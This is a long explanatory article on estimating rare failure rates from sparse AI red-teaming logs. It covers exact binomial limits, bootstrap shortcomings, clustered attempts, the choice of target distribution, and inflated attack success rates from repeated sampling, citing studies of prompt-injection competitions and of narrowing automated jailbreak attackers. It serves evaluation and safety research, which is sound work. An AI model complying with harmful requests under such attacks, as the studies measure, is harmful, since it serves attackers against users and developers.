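# Confidence intervals for rare failure rates in sparsely sampled AI red-teaming data

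## What is a failure rate in a thinly tested region, and what would an interval for it mean?

In red teaming, people or other models attack an AI model to find inputs that make it misbehave. A red-team log records each attempt's input, the model's response, and a judge's verdict on whether the response was a failure. The judge is a person or another model, and a failure is a response that a stated rule counts as unacceptable, such as compliance with a harmful request. Developers have long used these logs as lists of weaknesses to repair. Increasingly, they also use them to compute failure rates, dividing the number of failures by the number of attempts.

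Attackers spread their attempts very unevenly. One kind of attack may have thousands of attempts behind it and another a few dozen, or none. Where attempts are scarce and failures rare, a raw percentage means little, and an analyst needs a range of failure rates consistent with the data. Classical statistics calculates that range from counts. A second method, from machine learning, fits a statistical model to the whole log. This model, called a trained estimator, predicts the probability of failure for any input. The analyst refits it on many random resamples of the log and uses the disagreement among the refitted models as a measure of uncertainty. How useful this method is depends on whether the disagreement separates uncertainty about the model from chance variation.

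### What someone has to fix before the rate exists

Take one input x and send it to the model many times. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the responses differ, and some fraction p(x) of them are failures. A region is a part of the input space that some feature marks out: a topic, an attack style, a position in an embedding (a numerical map on which similar texts lie close together). The target distribution is the distribution of inputs that the claim is about, such as deployment traffic or the attempts of one kind of attacker. The failure rate of a region R is the average of p(x) over the target distribution inside R:

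failure rate of R = E[ p(X) | X lies in R ], with X drawn from the target distribution.

The measured failure rate depends on the evaluation as well as the model. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that altering how harm is elicited, the scoring rule, the threat model or the sampling protocol changes the measured rate even though the model stays the same.

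Even within one region, the failure rate depends on the target distribution. Suppose a region contains two kinds of role-play attack, one that works 1% of the time and one that works 10% of the time. If nine in ten real attempts are the weaker kind, the region's failure rate is 1.9%. If the two kinds are equally common, it is 5.5%. Kaur points out that even a test with no failures puts no upper bound on the deployment failure rate unless some assumption links the test inputs to the deployment inputs, because the failures may be among inputs that users often send but testers almost never tried.

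The failure rate can also depend on decoding settings, which control how the model picks its words. The best known is temperature, and higher values make the choice more random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that one small model failed about 5.5% of the time at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. But in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), three models stayed broadly stable across temperatures, and a fourth, GPT-OSS 20B, failed less often as the temperature rose.

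The failure rule has to define a trial as well as an unacceptable response. An input that fails in 1% of responses has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 392 responses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, and the 31% came from grading a single response. Kaur describes a milder case in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reports 4 harmful outcomes among 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. A reader can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is the one users would experience.

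Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of a population quantity, which is defined only once someone has specified the success criteria, the distribution of attack goals and the conditions of the attack. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming as measurement, takes the same approach. Without those choices, a confidence interval has no defined quantity to estimate.

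### Why red-team logs are lopsided

Attackers are looking for failures, so they go back to where they have already found some. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to plant hostile instructions in emails, files and web pages that AI agents read. They made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Participants switched freely between models and scenarios, and a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Five clusters of near-identical attacks worked across several scenarios and models, and four of those clusters came from one person each.

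Automated attackers also narrow the range of attacks they try. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, studied an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning with success as its only reward. In three runs, one family of attacks, hypothetical framing, rose from 7–8% of attempts over the first three updates to 41–74% over the last three. An attempt was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest relative in the previous round had succeeded. Late in one run, more than four in five attempts opened with the same four words. Retraining the target model during training of the attacker delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it, although that comparison rests on one run per condition. In the companion study, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the variety of attacks fell to 61–63% of its starting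 level in three runs while success kept rising. A log from such an attacker can grow by many thousands of entries and add almost nothing outside a small part of the input space.

Human red-teaming often produces very few attempts. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 participants made 82 attempts in total during 45-minute sessions, which would be about eight per region if split evenly among ten regions. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a manager's choice between fifty testers who each range widely for an hour and five experts who each spend ten hours on a single attack category. Both plans take fifty hours, but the first yields a few attempts everywhere, while the second yields many attempts at some attack styles and none at others.

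Reweighting the attempts can correct part of this imbalance, under conditions of its own, but no weight helps a region that nobody attacked.

### Why regions are a sensible unit

A failure rate is more useful for a region of the input space than for a single prompt, which is too specific, or for the whole space, which mixes weak spots with strong ones. There is some evidence that failures cluster in such regions. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) placed prompts on a 25 by 25 grid, with one axis for how indirectly a prompt makes its request and the other for how much authority the speaker claims. For each model, a search algorithm used 15,000 queries, altering prompts to fill as many cells as it could with the worst response it could provoke. Two judge models scored the responses from 0 to 1 on ten kinds of harm, and the highest of the ten scores counted. On Llama-3-8B,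 370 of the 394 filled cells (93.9%) scored above 0.5, compared with 146 of 227 (64.3%) on GPT-OSS-20B and none on GPT-5-Mini. The high-scoring cells formed extended areas, with one covering nearly the whole grid for Llama-3-8B and several scattered across it for GPT-OSS-20B.

Each cell keeps only the worst prompt that the search found there, and the score measures severity, so those percentages are not failure rates. In a cell that scores 0.9, nearly every prompt might draw a harmful answer, or only one in thousands might. The percentages also leave out the cells that the search never filled, 231 of 625 on Llama-3-8B and 398 on GPT-OSS-20B. The maps do support a weaker claim, that bad prompts tend to have bad neighbours, so a region drawn along features like these groups prompts that behave similarly. That claim is less certain for GPT-OSS-20B, where small shifts in a prompt's position flipped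 the score between high and low.

The choice of feature used to define regions also matters. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used questions built from templates with interchangeable parts. Failures were concentrated at a few values of certain parameters but spread roughly evenly across names, drinks and places, so dividing the questions into regions by name would have been useless. More recent mapping efforts, such as *EvoFlint* (2026), cover longer conversations, which have even more possible regions.

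An invented log for one model illustrates the situations that arise. Its four regions differ in attack style but use the same decoding settings and failure rule.

| Region | Attempts | Failures | Observed share | The question it poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% | Does the rate among these attempts match the rate under the target distribution? |
| B | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | How much can one failure reveal about the rate? |
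| C | 40 | 0 | 0% | How high could the rate be when nobody has seen a failure? |
| D | 0 | 0 | none | Can attempts made elsewhere support any claim at all? |

Region B looks slightly worse than A, and C looks safer than either. But a single verdict separates B from C.

### Confidence intervals and coverage

Suppose a model's true failure rate in region B is 2.5%. A hundred red teams test this model separately, each drawing 40 fresh inputs from the target distribution within B and collecting one response to each. By chance alone, about 36 teams will see no failures, 37 will see one, 19 will see two, and 8 will see three or more.

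Each team now applies the same recipe to its count and reports an interval. Coverage is the share of such intervals that would contain the true rate if the data collection were repeated without end. A 95% confidence interval comes from a recipe whose coverage is at least 95%, whatever the true rate is. In this setting, a recipe that reported "exactly zero" for every team without a failure would fall short of 95%, because it would miss the true rate about 36 times in a hundred for that reason alone.

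The 95% therefore describes how often the method would produce an interval containing the true rate if the sampling were repeated many times. Any one team's interval either contains the true rate of 2.5% or does not, and the team cannot tell which. The 95% also depends on how the attempts are sampled. If the calculation assumes random draws from the target distribution, but the attempts came from a few enthusiasts repeating what worked last week, the calculated coverage applies to a sampling process that the team did not use.

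A Bayesian credible interval gives something closer to what people usually want to know. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates before seeing the log, updates it with the data, and reports a range that holds 95% of the resulting probability. Given the prior, it is then correct to say that the rate lies in this range with 95% probability. In region A, 2,000 attempts outweigh most reasonable priors, so the credible interval and the confidence interval nearly coincide. Region D has no data, so its credible interval depends only on the prior. An analyst who began by treating all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely will report 2.5% to 97.5%, and one who began convinced that failures are rare will report a narrow range near zero. A confidence interval from D's own counts can only run from 0 to 100%.

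### Four reasons to be unsure

Even when the failure rate is known, the next response is uncertain. This is outcome noise, which the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, many did not work again on the model they had first broken, though at least half did for the Claude and GPT families. If an input causes a failure half the time, further study won't make its next result predictable.

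Sampling noise is the variation among the hundred teams that arises because each log is a finite draw, and another draw would have given a different count. It comes from both outcome noise and chance differences in which inputs were drawn. Unlike outcome noise, it shrinks as attempts accumulate, and ten times as many attempts cut the typical error by a factor of about three. Bootstrapping simulates this variation by randomly redrawing from the log.

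Trained estimators add uncertainty that plain counting does not have. If we fit the same neural network to the same log twice, from different random starting weights, the first fit might predict a failure rate of 0.5% for region C and the second 2%. This difference is seed variance, which comes from random initialisation and the order in which training presents the data.

Seed variance is one part of model uncertainty, the doubt about which failure-rate function is right. The rest comes from the choice of model class and how it extrapolates. For example, a logistic regression might extend a trend from regions A and B into region D and predict a 6% failure rate there, while a nearest-neighbour method might average the closest logged attempts and predict 2%. Each prediction might barely change across resamples and seeds. Choosing between them requires attempts in D or an assumption about how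 D resembles the regions around it.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) make similar distinctions in *Position*, a critique of current uncertainty methods. They separate uncertainty from the data, uncertainty from the training procedure, and the systematic error that remains after averaging over both, and they add a change of distribution between training and use. They classify all four as epistemic uncertainty, which is usually contrasted with aleatoric uncertainty.

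Other authors use the term "epistemic uncertainty" differently. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) found papers that define it by the density of the training data, by information gain, or by the variance of predictions, which are different quantities and need not agree. Aleatoric uncertainty, the part attributed to irreducible noise, also depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that apparent noise under one model can turn out to be structure under a richer one. An analyst who knows only that an attempt fell in region A must treat the differences between its prompts as chance, while an estimator that uses the prompt's text may predict some of them.

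*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper about language-model agents, gives an example that applies to region D. Suppose only two estimators remain plausible for some input, one that predicts certain failure and one that predicts certain safety. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between estimators, but close to its minimum if it means the number of estimators that remain plausible. If it means distance from the data, it depends on how far away the nearest attempts are. The spread of an ensemble measures disagreement, so an analyst who reports it as "epistemic uncertainty" has not said how far the input is from anything tested.

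## What do raw counts and the ordinary bootstrap say when failures are few or absent?

Region C's log holds 40 attempts and no failures. The simplest bound on its failure rate uses only those two numbers and assumes only that the attempts are independent draws from the target distribution inside C. The same reasoning applies to region B, which has one failure. The bootstrap is a popular alternative because it works for almost any statistic, but it gives too narrow an interval in B and no usable interval in C.

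### The upper limit after a clean log

Suppose the true failure rate in C is p. One attempt avoids failure with probability 1 − p, and 40 independent attempts all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^40. If p is 1%, that probability is 67%, so a clean log is unsurprising. If p is 5%, it is 13%, and if p is 10%, it is 1.5%. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which the probability of a clean log falls to exactly 5%. For n attempts:

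(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 40 the limit is 7.2%. If a region's true rate were higher than that, 40 attempts would yield no failures less than 5% of the time. C's data are therefore compatible with a rate more than three times the 2.0% observed in A, even though C looked like the safest region in the log.

For small p, the equation reduces to p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p. This approximation is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For C, the rule gives 7.5%, slightly above the exact figure. Kaur applies the exact formula to safety benchmarks and gets an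 upper limit of 0.57% for 520 prompts with no failures and 0.14% for 2,100.

If no attempt has failed, the lower limit is zero regardless of the number of attempts, because a model that never fails would produce the same log. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as a limitation of the exact method, since getting a lower limit above zero can take an enormous number of samples when failures are rare. The upper limit usually matters more for a safety claim.

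The 7.2% is a one-sided limit, which puts all of the 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% on each side, which raises C's upper limit to 8.8%. Analysts should choose between the two before they see the count, and report which they used.

### Bounding many regions at once

The 5% risk of error applies to a single region chosen before anyone looks at its log. Suppose a red team divides the input space into 200 regions, makes 40 attempts in each, and every region has a true failure rate of 7.5%. About nine of the 200 logs will show no failures by chance. If the team picks out those regions and reports an upper limit of 7.2% for each, every one of those limits will be below the true rate.

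The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the permitted error among the regions. The chance that at least one limit fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances. If each of 200 limits fails at most 0.025% of the time, all of them hold at least 95% of the time, whether or not the regions' results are related. The limit for a region with no failures in 40 attempts becomes 1 − (0.05/200)^(1/40), or 18.7%. To bring it back to 7.2%, the team would need 111 attempts per region without a failure. With 2,000 regions and 40 attempts in each, the limit would rise only to 23.3%.

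Combining separate limits also makes the overall limit needlessly high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism of the rule of three compounds when people combine several probabilities. If ten regions have equal shares of the target distribution and 40 clean attempts each, averaging their ten limits gives 7.2%, but treating the 400 clean attempts as one sample limits the average rate to 0.75%. The 0.75% limit applies only to the average. One region could still have a rate of 7% if the other nine had rates near zero, and ruling this out requires an assumption about how similar the regions are.

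### Exact and approximate intervals for a few failures

Region B needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, finds both by the reasoning used for C. Its upper limit is the rate at which 40 attempts would produce one failure or none only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)^40 + 40p(1 − p)^39 = 0.025, which gives p = 13.2%.

Its lower limit is the rate at which 40 attempts would produce one failure or more only 2.5% of the time:

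1 − (1 − p)^40 = 0.025, which gives p = 0.06%.

Statisticians call this interval exact because it directly uses the binomial distribution, which describes the number of failures in n independent attempts. Two common alternatives approximate the binomial with a bell curve. The normal interval (also called the Wald interval) extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed share q, with a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). The Wilson interval includes every rate p for which q lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, but calculates the standard error from p instead of q. This difference matters most when q is zero, which makes the standard error zero for the normal interval but not for Wilson's.

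| Region | Failures / attempts | Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | Wilson | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 / 2,000 | 1.4% to 2.7% | 1.5% to 2.7% | 1.4% to 2.6% |
| B | 1 / 40 | 0.06% to 13.2% | 0.4% to 12.9% | −2.3% to 7.3% |
| C | 0 / 40 | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 0% |

In region A, the choice of method makes little difference. In B, the normal interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper limit is far below the exact one. In C, the normal interval has zero width. Medical statisticians had reached the same conclusion by the 1990s. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) recommends exact binomial limits when a study records few or no adverse events.

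Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends normal intervals for language-model evaluations and considers bootstrapping unnecessary in simple cases. He relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. This is sound for the benchmarks he has in mind, which have thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against doing the same for small benchmarks in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions each. Even at 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short, while Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones came close to 95%.

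Those simulations drew the true rate uniformly between 0 and 100%, so few of them resemble a red-team log with rare failures. They also favour the Bayesian interval, because its prior was the same uniform distribution, and a credible interval has the right average coverage when the true rates are drawn from its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues tested mismatched priors, the Bayesian interval's coverage generally stayed at or above the normal interval's.

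*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) tests intervals on a simulated event with a probability of one in a million, using samples large enough to expect between 5 and 100 occurrences. A naive estimate is the observed share of occurrences, without the sampling methods that make rare events easier to study. With five expected occurrences, the normal interval contained the true probability 87% of the time, Wilson's 96.3% and the exact interval 98.0%. With 30 expected occurrences, the figures were 93.1%, 94.5% and 95.5%. The number of failures therefore matters more than the number of attempts, and a log with millions of entries can still contain too few failures for the normal interval to be reliable.

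Region B has fewer failures than any of these cases. If its true rate is 2.5%, coverage calculated from the binomial distribution is about 64% for the normal interval, 92% for Wilson's and 98% for the exact one. Wilson's coverage moves above and below 95% as the true rate changes. The exact interval's coverage never falls below 95%, but the interval is wider than necessary because failures come in whole numbers and the method rounds in the cautious direction. Bai and Lam recommend the exact interval when the analyst needs guaranteed coverage and Wilson's otherwise. A safety claim about a thinly tested region usually needs that guarantee.

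An interval can have good coverage and still be useless, as one from 0 to 100% is. McGrath and Burke (2023), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, therefore measure the margin of error as a fraction of the rate itself, and suggest keeping that fraction between 10% and 50%. Region A meets this standard, with a margin of about a third of its observed rate. In region B, the exact interval's half-width is more than two and a half times the observed rate. By McGrath and Burke's formula for the normal interval, estimating a rate of 2.5% to within half its value takes about 600 attempts. For a relative margin of 40% at a true rate of 1%, the exact interval needs about 3,300 attempts, compared with 2,500 for Wilson's.

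The interval also depends on why the red team stopped. The calculation for B assumes that the team decided on 40 attempts in advance. If the team had instead planned to continue until the first failure, and that failure came on attempt 40, the number of attempts would be random. Bai and Lam give an exact interval for this design, which for B runs from 0.06% to 9.0%. Its upper limit is about four percentage points lower, although the log is the same. A red team that stops once it causes a failure, as attackers often do, should record that rule.

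### How the ordinary bootstrap works, and where it fails

The bootstrap replaces the binomial formula with simulation. For region B it goes as follows.

1. Write the 40 verdicts on 40 slips of paper, one marked "failure" and 39 marked "no failure".
2. Draw a slip, note it, put it back, and repeat until there are 40 draws. This is one resample. Some of the original attempts appear in it several times and others not at all.
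3. Compute the failure rate in the resample.
4. Repeat thousands of times and sort the resulting rates.
5. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

The bootstrap assumes that failure rates in resamples vary around the log's rate much as rates in logs vary around the true rate. In B, each draw has a 1 in 40 chance of picking the failure, so the number of failures in a resample varies just as the hundred red teams' counts did at a true rate of 2.5%. A resample misses the failure with probability (39/40)^40, or 36%, and contains it four or more times with probability under 2%. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are therefore 0 and 3/40, which gives an interval from 0% to 7.5%.

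The exact upper limit was 13.2%. The bootstrap's upper limit is too low because the method simulates logs only at the observed failure rate of 2.5% and does not test which higher rates could have produced the observed log. If the true rate were 10%, 40 attempts would yield one failure or none about 8% of the time. That is too often to rule out a rate of 10%, yet the bootstrap interval excludes it.

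Region C has no failures among its 40 samples, so every bootstrap resample has a failure rate of 0% and the interval is the single point 0. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) describes the same problem in climate research, where some simulations contain no extreme events.

Taking more resamples does not help, because the problem is too few attempts. More resamples make the percentiles more precise, but the distribution they come from is still wrong. In B that distribution is known exactly, and a million resamples would only confirm that the limits are 0% and 7.5%. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples per interval and still found too little coverage.

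*On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (2024) cites a proof that the worst-case coverage of a bootstrap interval for a proportion is zero at every sample size. Coverage gets this low because a log with no failures produces an interval containing only zero, which misses any positive true rate. At a true rate of 0.1%, 96% of logs with 40 attempts have no failures. Larger logs have the same problem at lower true rates.

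### Repairs to the bootstrap

Statisticians have proposed many variants of the bootstrap. The following table applies five versions to B and C, with the exact interval for comparison.

| Method | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary percentile bootstrap | 0% to 7.5% | 0% only |
| Bootstrap-t | no finite upper limit | undefined |
| Parametric bootstrap at the observed rate | 0% to 7.5% | 0% only |
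| Fractional random weights | 0.06% to 9.0% | 0% only |
| Ordinary bootstrap after adding two invented attempts | 0% to 11.9% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Exact interval | 0.06% to 13.2% | 0% to 8.8% |

The bootstrap-t divides each resample's deviation from the original estimate by that resample's own standard error. In B, 36% of resamples contain no failures, so their standard error is zero and the division gives minus infinity. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) notes that the interval can become infinitely long when such resamples are frequent enough, and B's 36% is far above the required 2.5%. Discarding these resamples would produce a finite interval, but the severe-weather paper finds no clear justification for doing so.

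A parametric bootstrap simulates new logs from a fitted formula instead of redrawing the old entries. If attempts are independent and share a single failure rate, the formula is the binomial distribution at the observed share, so the method gives the same results as the ordinary bootstrap. It does work if the analyst simulates logs at many candidate rates and finds the rate at which only 5% of them contain no failures. For C that rate is 7.2%, which is the exact limit computed by simulation.

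Fractional random weights have an advantage over ordinary resampling when failures are few. An ordinary resample gives each attempt a whole-number weight, often zero. In *Applications of the Fractional-Random-Weight Bootstrap*, Xu, Gotwalt and colleagues instead draw a positive random weight for each attempt from an exponential distribution and rescale the weights to sum to n. Every resample of B therefore includes its one failure, so the lower limit is above zero and close to the exact one. The upper limit rises to 9.0% but is still too low. In a reweighted log, the same random weights can multiply the correction weights.

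Fractional weights have a greater advantage when the analyst fits a model with several categories. Xu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to 5,509 companies, of which 49 had defaulted on their debts. Only one of the 80 construction companies had defaulted, much as B has one failure. Ordinary resamples often omitted that default, and the interval for the construction coefficient ran from −12.67 to 3.33. With fractional weights, it ran from −2.90 to 1.69. In a separate simulation of equipment lifetimes, however, the two methods had similar coverage, and some of their limits covered the true value too rarely when 10 or fewer failures were expected. Fractional weights prevent calculations from breaking down, but they add no information about the rate. All 40 outcomes in C are zeros, so the estimated rate is zero whatever the weights.

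The remaining fix in the table adds invented observations to the data. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data* (2026) tested bootstrap intervals for rates near 0% or 100%. The percentile version was erratic with fewer than 50 observations, and a version that corrects for bias and skew (BCa) did better. The paper recommends adding one invented success and one invented failure instead. Adding both to C and resampling all 42 entries gives an interval from 0% to 7.1%.

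This fixes the all-zero case, but the upper limit comes from the invented failure, and adding half a failure or two failures would give a different limit. The Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend also relies on invented data, since a prior that treats all rates as equally likely has the effect of adding one success and one failure. For C, this interval runs from 0.06% to 8.6%. The lower limit comes entirely from the prior, because C's log contains no failures.

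*Quantifying Uncertainty* (Zrimšek and Štrumbelj, 2024), a broader comparison, reported better results for the bootstrap. The double bootstrap, which resamples each resample to correct the interval, performed best across many statistics and sample sizes. But all the simulated data were continuous measurements, which almost never agree exactly. If all 40 verdicts are zeros, every resample of a resample is also all zeros, so the second round of resampling cannot correct the interval.

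### Attempts that come in families

So far we have treated each attempt as an independent draw. In real logs, one attacker may contribute dozens of attempts, or one prompt may appear in many paraphrases. Attempts that share an attacker or prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so 40 of them carry less information than 40 independent attempts. Miller found that accounting for such dependence raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage.

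The cluster bootstrap resamples whole families. If 20 attackers contributed to a region, each resample draws 20 attackers with replacement and includes every attempt by each one drawn. This method works when there are many families. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested it in simulated evaluations of 100 problems each from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems in which each template has many variants. Intervals that ignored the templates had 99% coverage when the problems came from 100 templates and 51% when they came from 10. The cluster bootstrap had 97% coverage with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10.

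On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 repositories, Qiu drew 40 tasks at a time, as many as the attempts in B or C. Coverage was 91% when the tasks came from eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With a single repository, every resample consists of the same 40 tasks, so the interval has no width. The same would happen in a region where one person made all the attempts.

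Rare failures make the problem worse than it is in Qiu's benchmarks. Suppose four attackers made ten attempts each in region B. The attacker who found the failure is missing from 32% of resamples, and the interval again runs from 0% to 7.5%, as it did when the attempts were treated as independent. The method can't adjust for clustering here because one failure isn't enough to tell whether failures cluster. In region C no family has any failures, so no resample does either, and the interval is again the point 0.

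The amount of clustering has to be estimated from other data. Qiu uses such data to estimate the correlation ρ between members of a family, then multiplies the ordinary margin of error by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where V is the number of problems per family. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% in the concentrated designs. Coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10 when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, a score that resembles attack success with retries. In C the correction fails because the margin of error it multiplies is zero.

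Analyzing a log with no failures but with prompt families requires a probability model that includes the correlation within each family. Kaur recommends the beta-binomial, in which each family has its own failure rate and the rates vary around an average. Suppose C's 40 attempts came from four prompt families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each. The one-sided upper limit would rise from 7.2% to 10.3%. If members of a family always succeeded or failed together, C would contain only four independent results, and the limit would be 52.7%. We can't tell from the log which of these limits is right, because 40 identical verdicts are compatible with any correlation.

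Kaur also suggests gauging the scale of the problem quickly by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ is the correlation within families. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, this leaves 29% of the nominal sample. Because the reduced number is only an approximation, she advises against putting it into the exact formula. For the four families in C, doing so would give a limit of 13.3%, three percentage points above the beta-binomial figure. Bowyer and colleagues found that, among the methods they tried on small evaluations with clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clustering had the right coverage.

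### How much evidence a clean log contains

An upper limit shows which rates remain plausible. A different calculation shows how far a clean log should shift someone's belief from one rate to another. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the failure rate is p and that it is half of p. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean log under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

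likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

Multiplying the prior odds on the higher rate by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the log. Region C's 40 clean attempts cut the odds of a 10% rate relative to a 5% rate by a factor of almost nine, which is strong evidence against the higher rate. They cut the odds of a 1% rate relative to a 0.5% rate by a factor of only 1.2.

At a failure rate of 1%, 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds and 458 are enough to cut them tenfold. Kaur also considers a standard that involves only one hypothesis, which requires that a model that fails 1% of the time have less than a 5% chance of a clean result. Meeting that standard takes 299 prompts. All three numbers are roughly inversely proportional to the rate, so at 0.1% they are about ten times as large.

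Any testing budget therefore has what Kaur calls an evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds. With 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For a tenfold reduction in the odds, the threshold is about 4.6 in 100,000. Such a test is still useful, since 100,000 clean prompts put an upper limit of about 3 in 100,000 on the rate. For the rarest and most serious failures, however, Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence than larger benchmarks.

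A clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. When a rate of 2.5% is compared with one of 1.25%, C's clean log shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 1.7, while B's single failure shifts them towards the higher rate by a factor of only 1.2. In a test of 520 prompts, one failure favours a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average. When a rate is compared with half that rate, one failure in 520 prompts is stronger evidence than none if the higher rate is below about 0.13%.

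These results assume approximately independent trials. In adaptive red teaming, an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each in light of the last response, has run one campaign, so the prompts can't be counted as a hundred independent trials. One campaign can still be very informative. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to match that at a failure rate of 0.1%.

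But the 90% has to be estimated, and Kaur proposes doing so by running the same campaign against a reference model known to have the weakness. Few developers report such a test, and without one an analyst can only count campaigns. If all 40 attempts in region C belonged to one attacker's adaptive campaign, n would be 1, and the formula for a log with no failures would give an upper limit of 95% on the rate at which such campaigns succeed.

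## How do the red team's choices and the judge's mistakes distort the rate?

The exact intervals for regions A, B and C assume that the attempts are random draws from the target distribution and that every verdict is correct. Red-team logs usually violate both assumptions, because attackers pick inputs they expect to work and judges mislabel some responses. More attempts do not fix either problem, because they only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

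### Whose failure rate is it?

Suppose that 90% of the attempts in a log are adversarial and fail 5% of the time, while the other 10% are ordinary requests that fail 0.01% of the time. The log's raw failure rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 0.01% = 4.5%.

If only 1% of deployment traffic is adversarial, the same model with the same two failure rates will fail far less often in use:

0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.01% = 0.06%.

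The two results differ by a factor of 75. An attack success rate is measured over the prompts the attackers chose, so 4.5% is a reasonable estimate for similar attackers but a badly misleading one for ordinary use.

An analyst who knows the mix of traffic can estimate the failure rates for ordinary and adversarial requests separately, then average them, weighting each by its share of traffic. But the upper limit on that average depends mostly on the ordinary requests, which the red team tests least. In a log of 2,000 attempts, only 200 would be ordinary requests, and most likely none of them would fail. The one-sided 95% upper limit for 200 attempts with no failures is 1.5%. Because ordinary requests make up 99% of traffic, the limit on the overall rate is also about 1.5%, or 25 times the true value, even if the 1,800 adversarial attempts give a precise estimate of the adversarial rate.

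Developers sometimes warn readers about this. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking says that the company built its production benchmarks around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Outsiders cannot see that traffic, so they need a substitute. OpenAI's alignment blog reports a test of one candidate, WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. For three recent models, WildChat predicted the production rate of undesirable behaviour to within a factor of about three on average. That is much better than a factor of 75, but still wider than region A's whole exact interval, whose upper limit is about twice its lower limit.

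### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of success rates supports a conclusion about safety only if it meets two conditions. The underlying quantities must be comparable (conceptual coherence), and each reported rate must be a good estimate of its quantity (measurement validity). As an analogy, they describe a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, which would be uninformative no matter how many patients it included.

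The published comparison of 89% with 31% lacks conceptual coherence because one method had 392 chances per prompt and the other had one. To see how much repetition achieves by itself, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study of 17 attack methods and sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat. They sampled 50 responses to each request at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests produced at least one success. In the earlier study, the best attack method had scored 88% on this model, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a new attack method clearly has to beat plain repetition before anyone credits its design.

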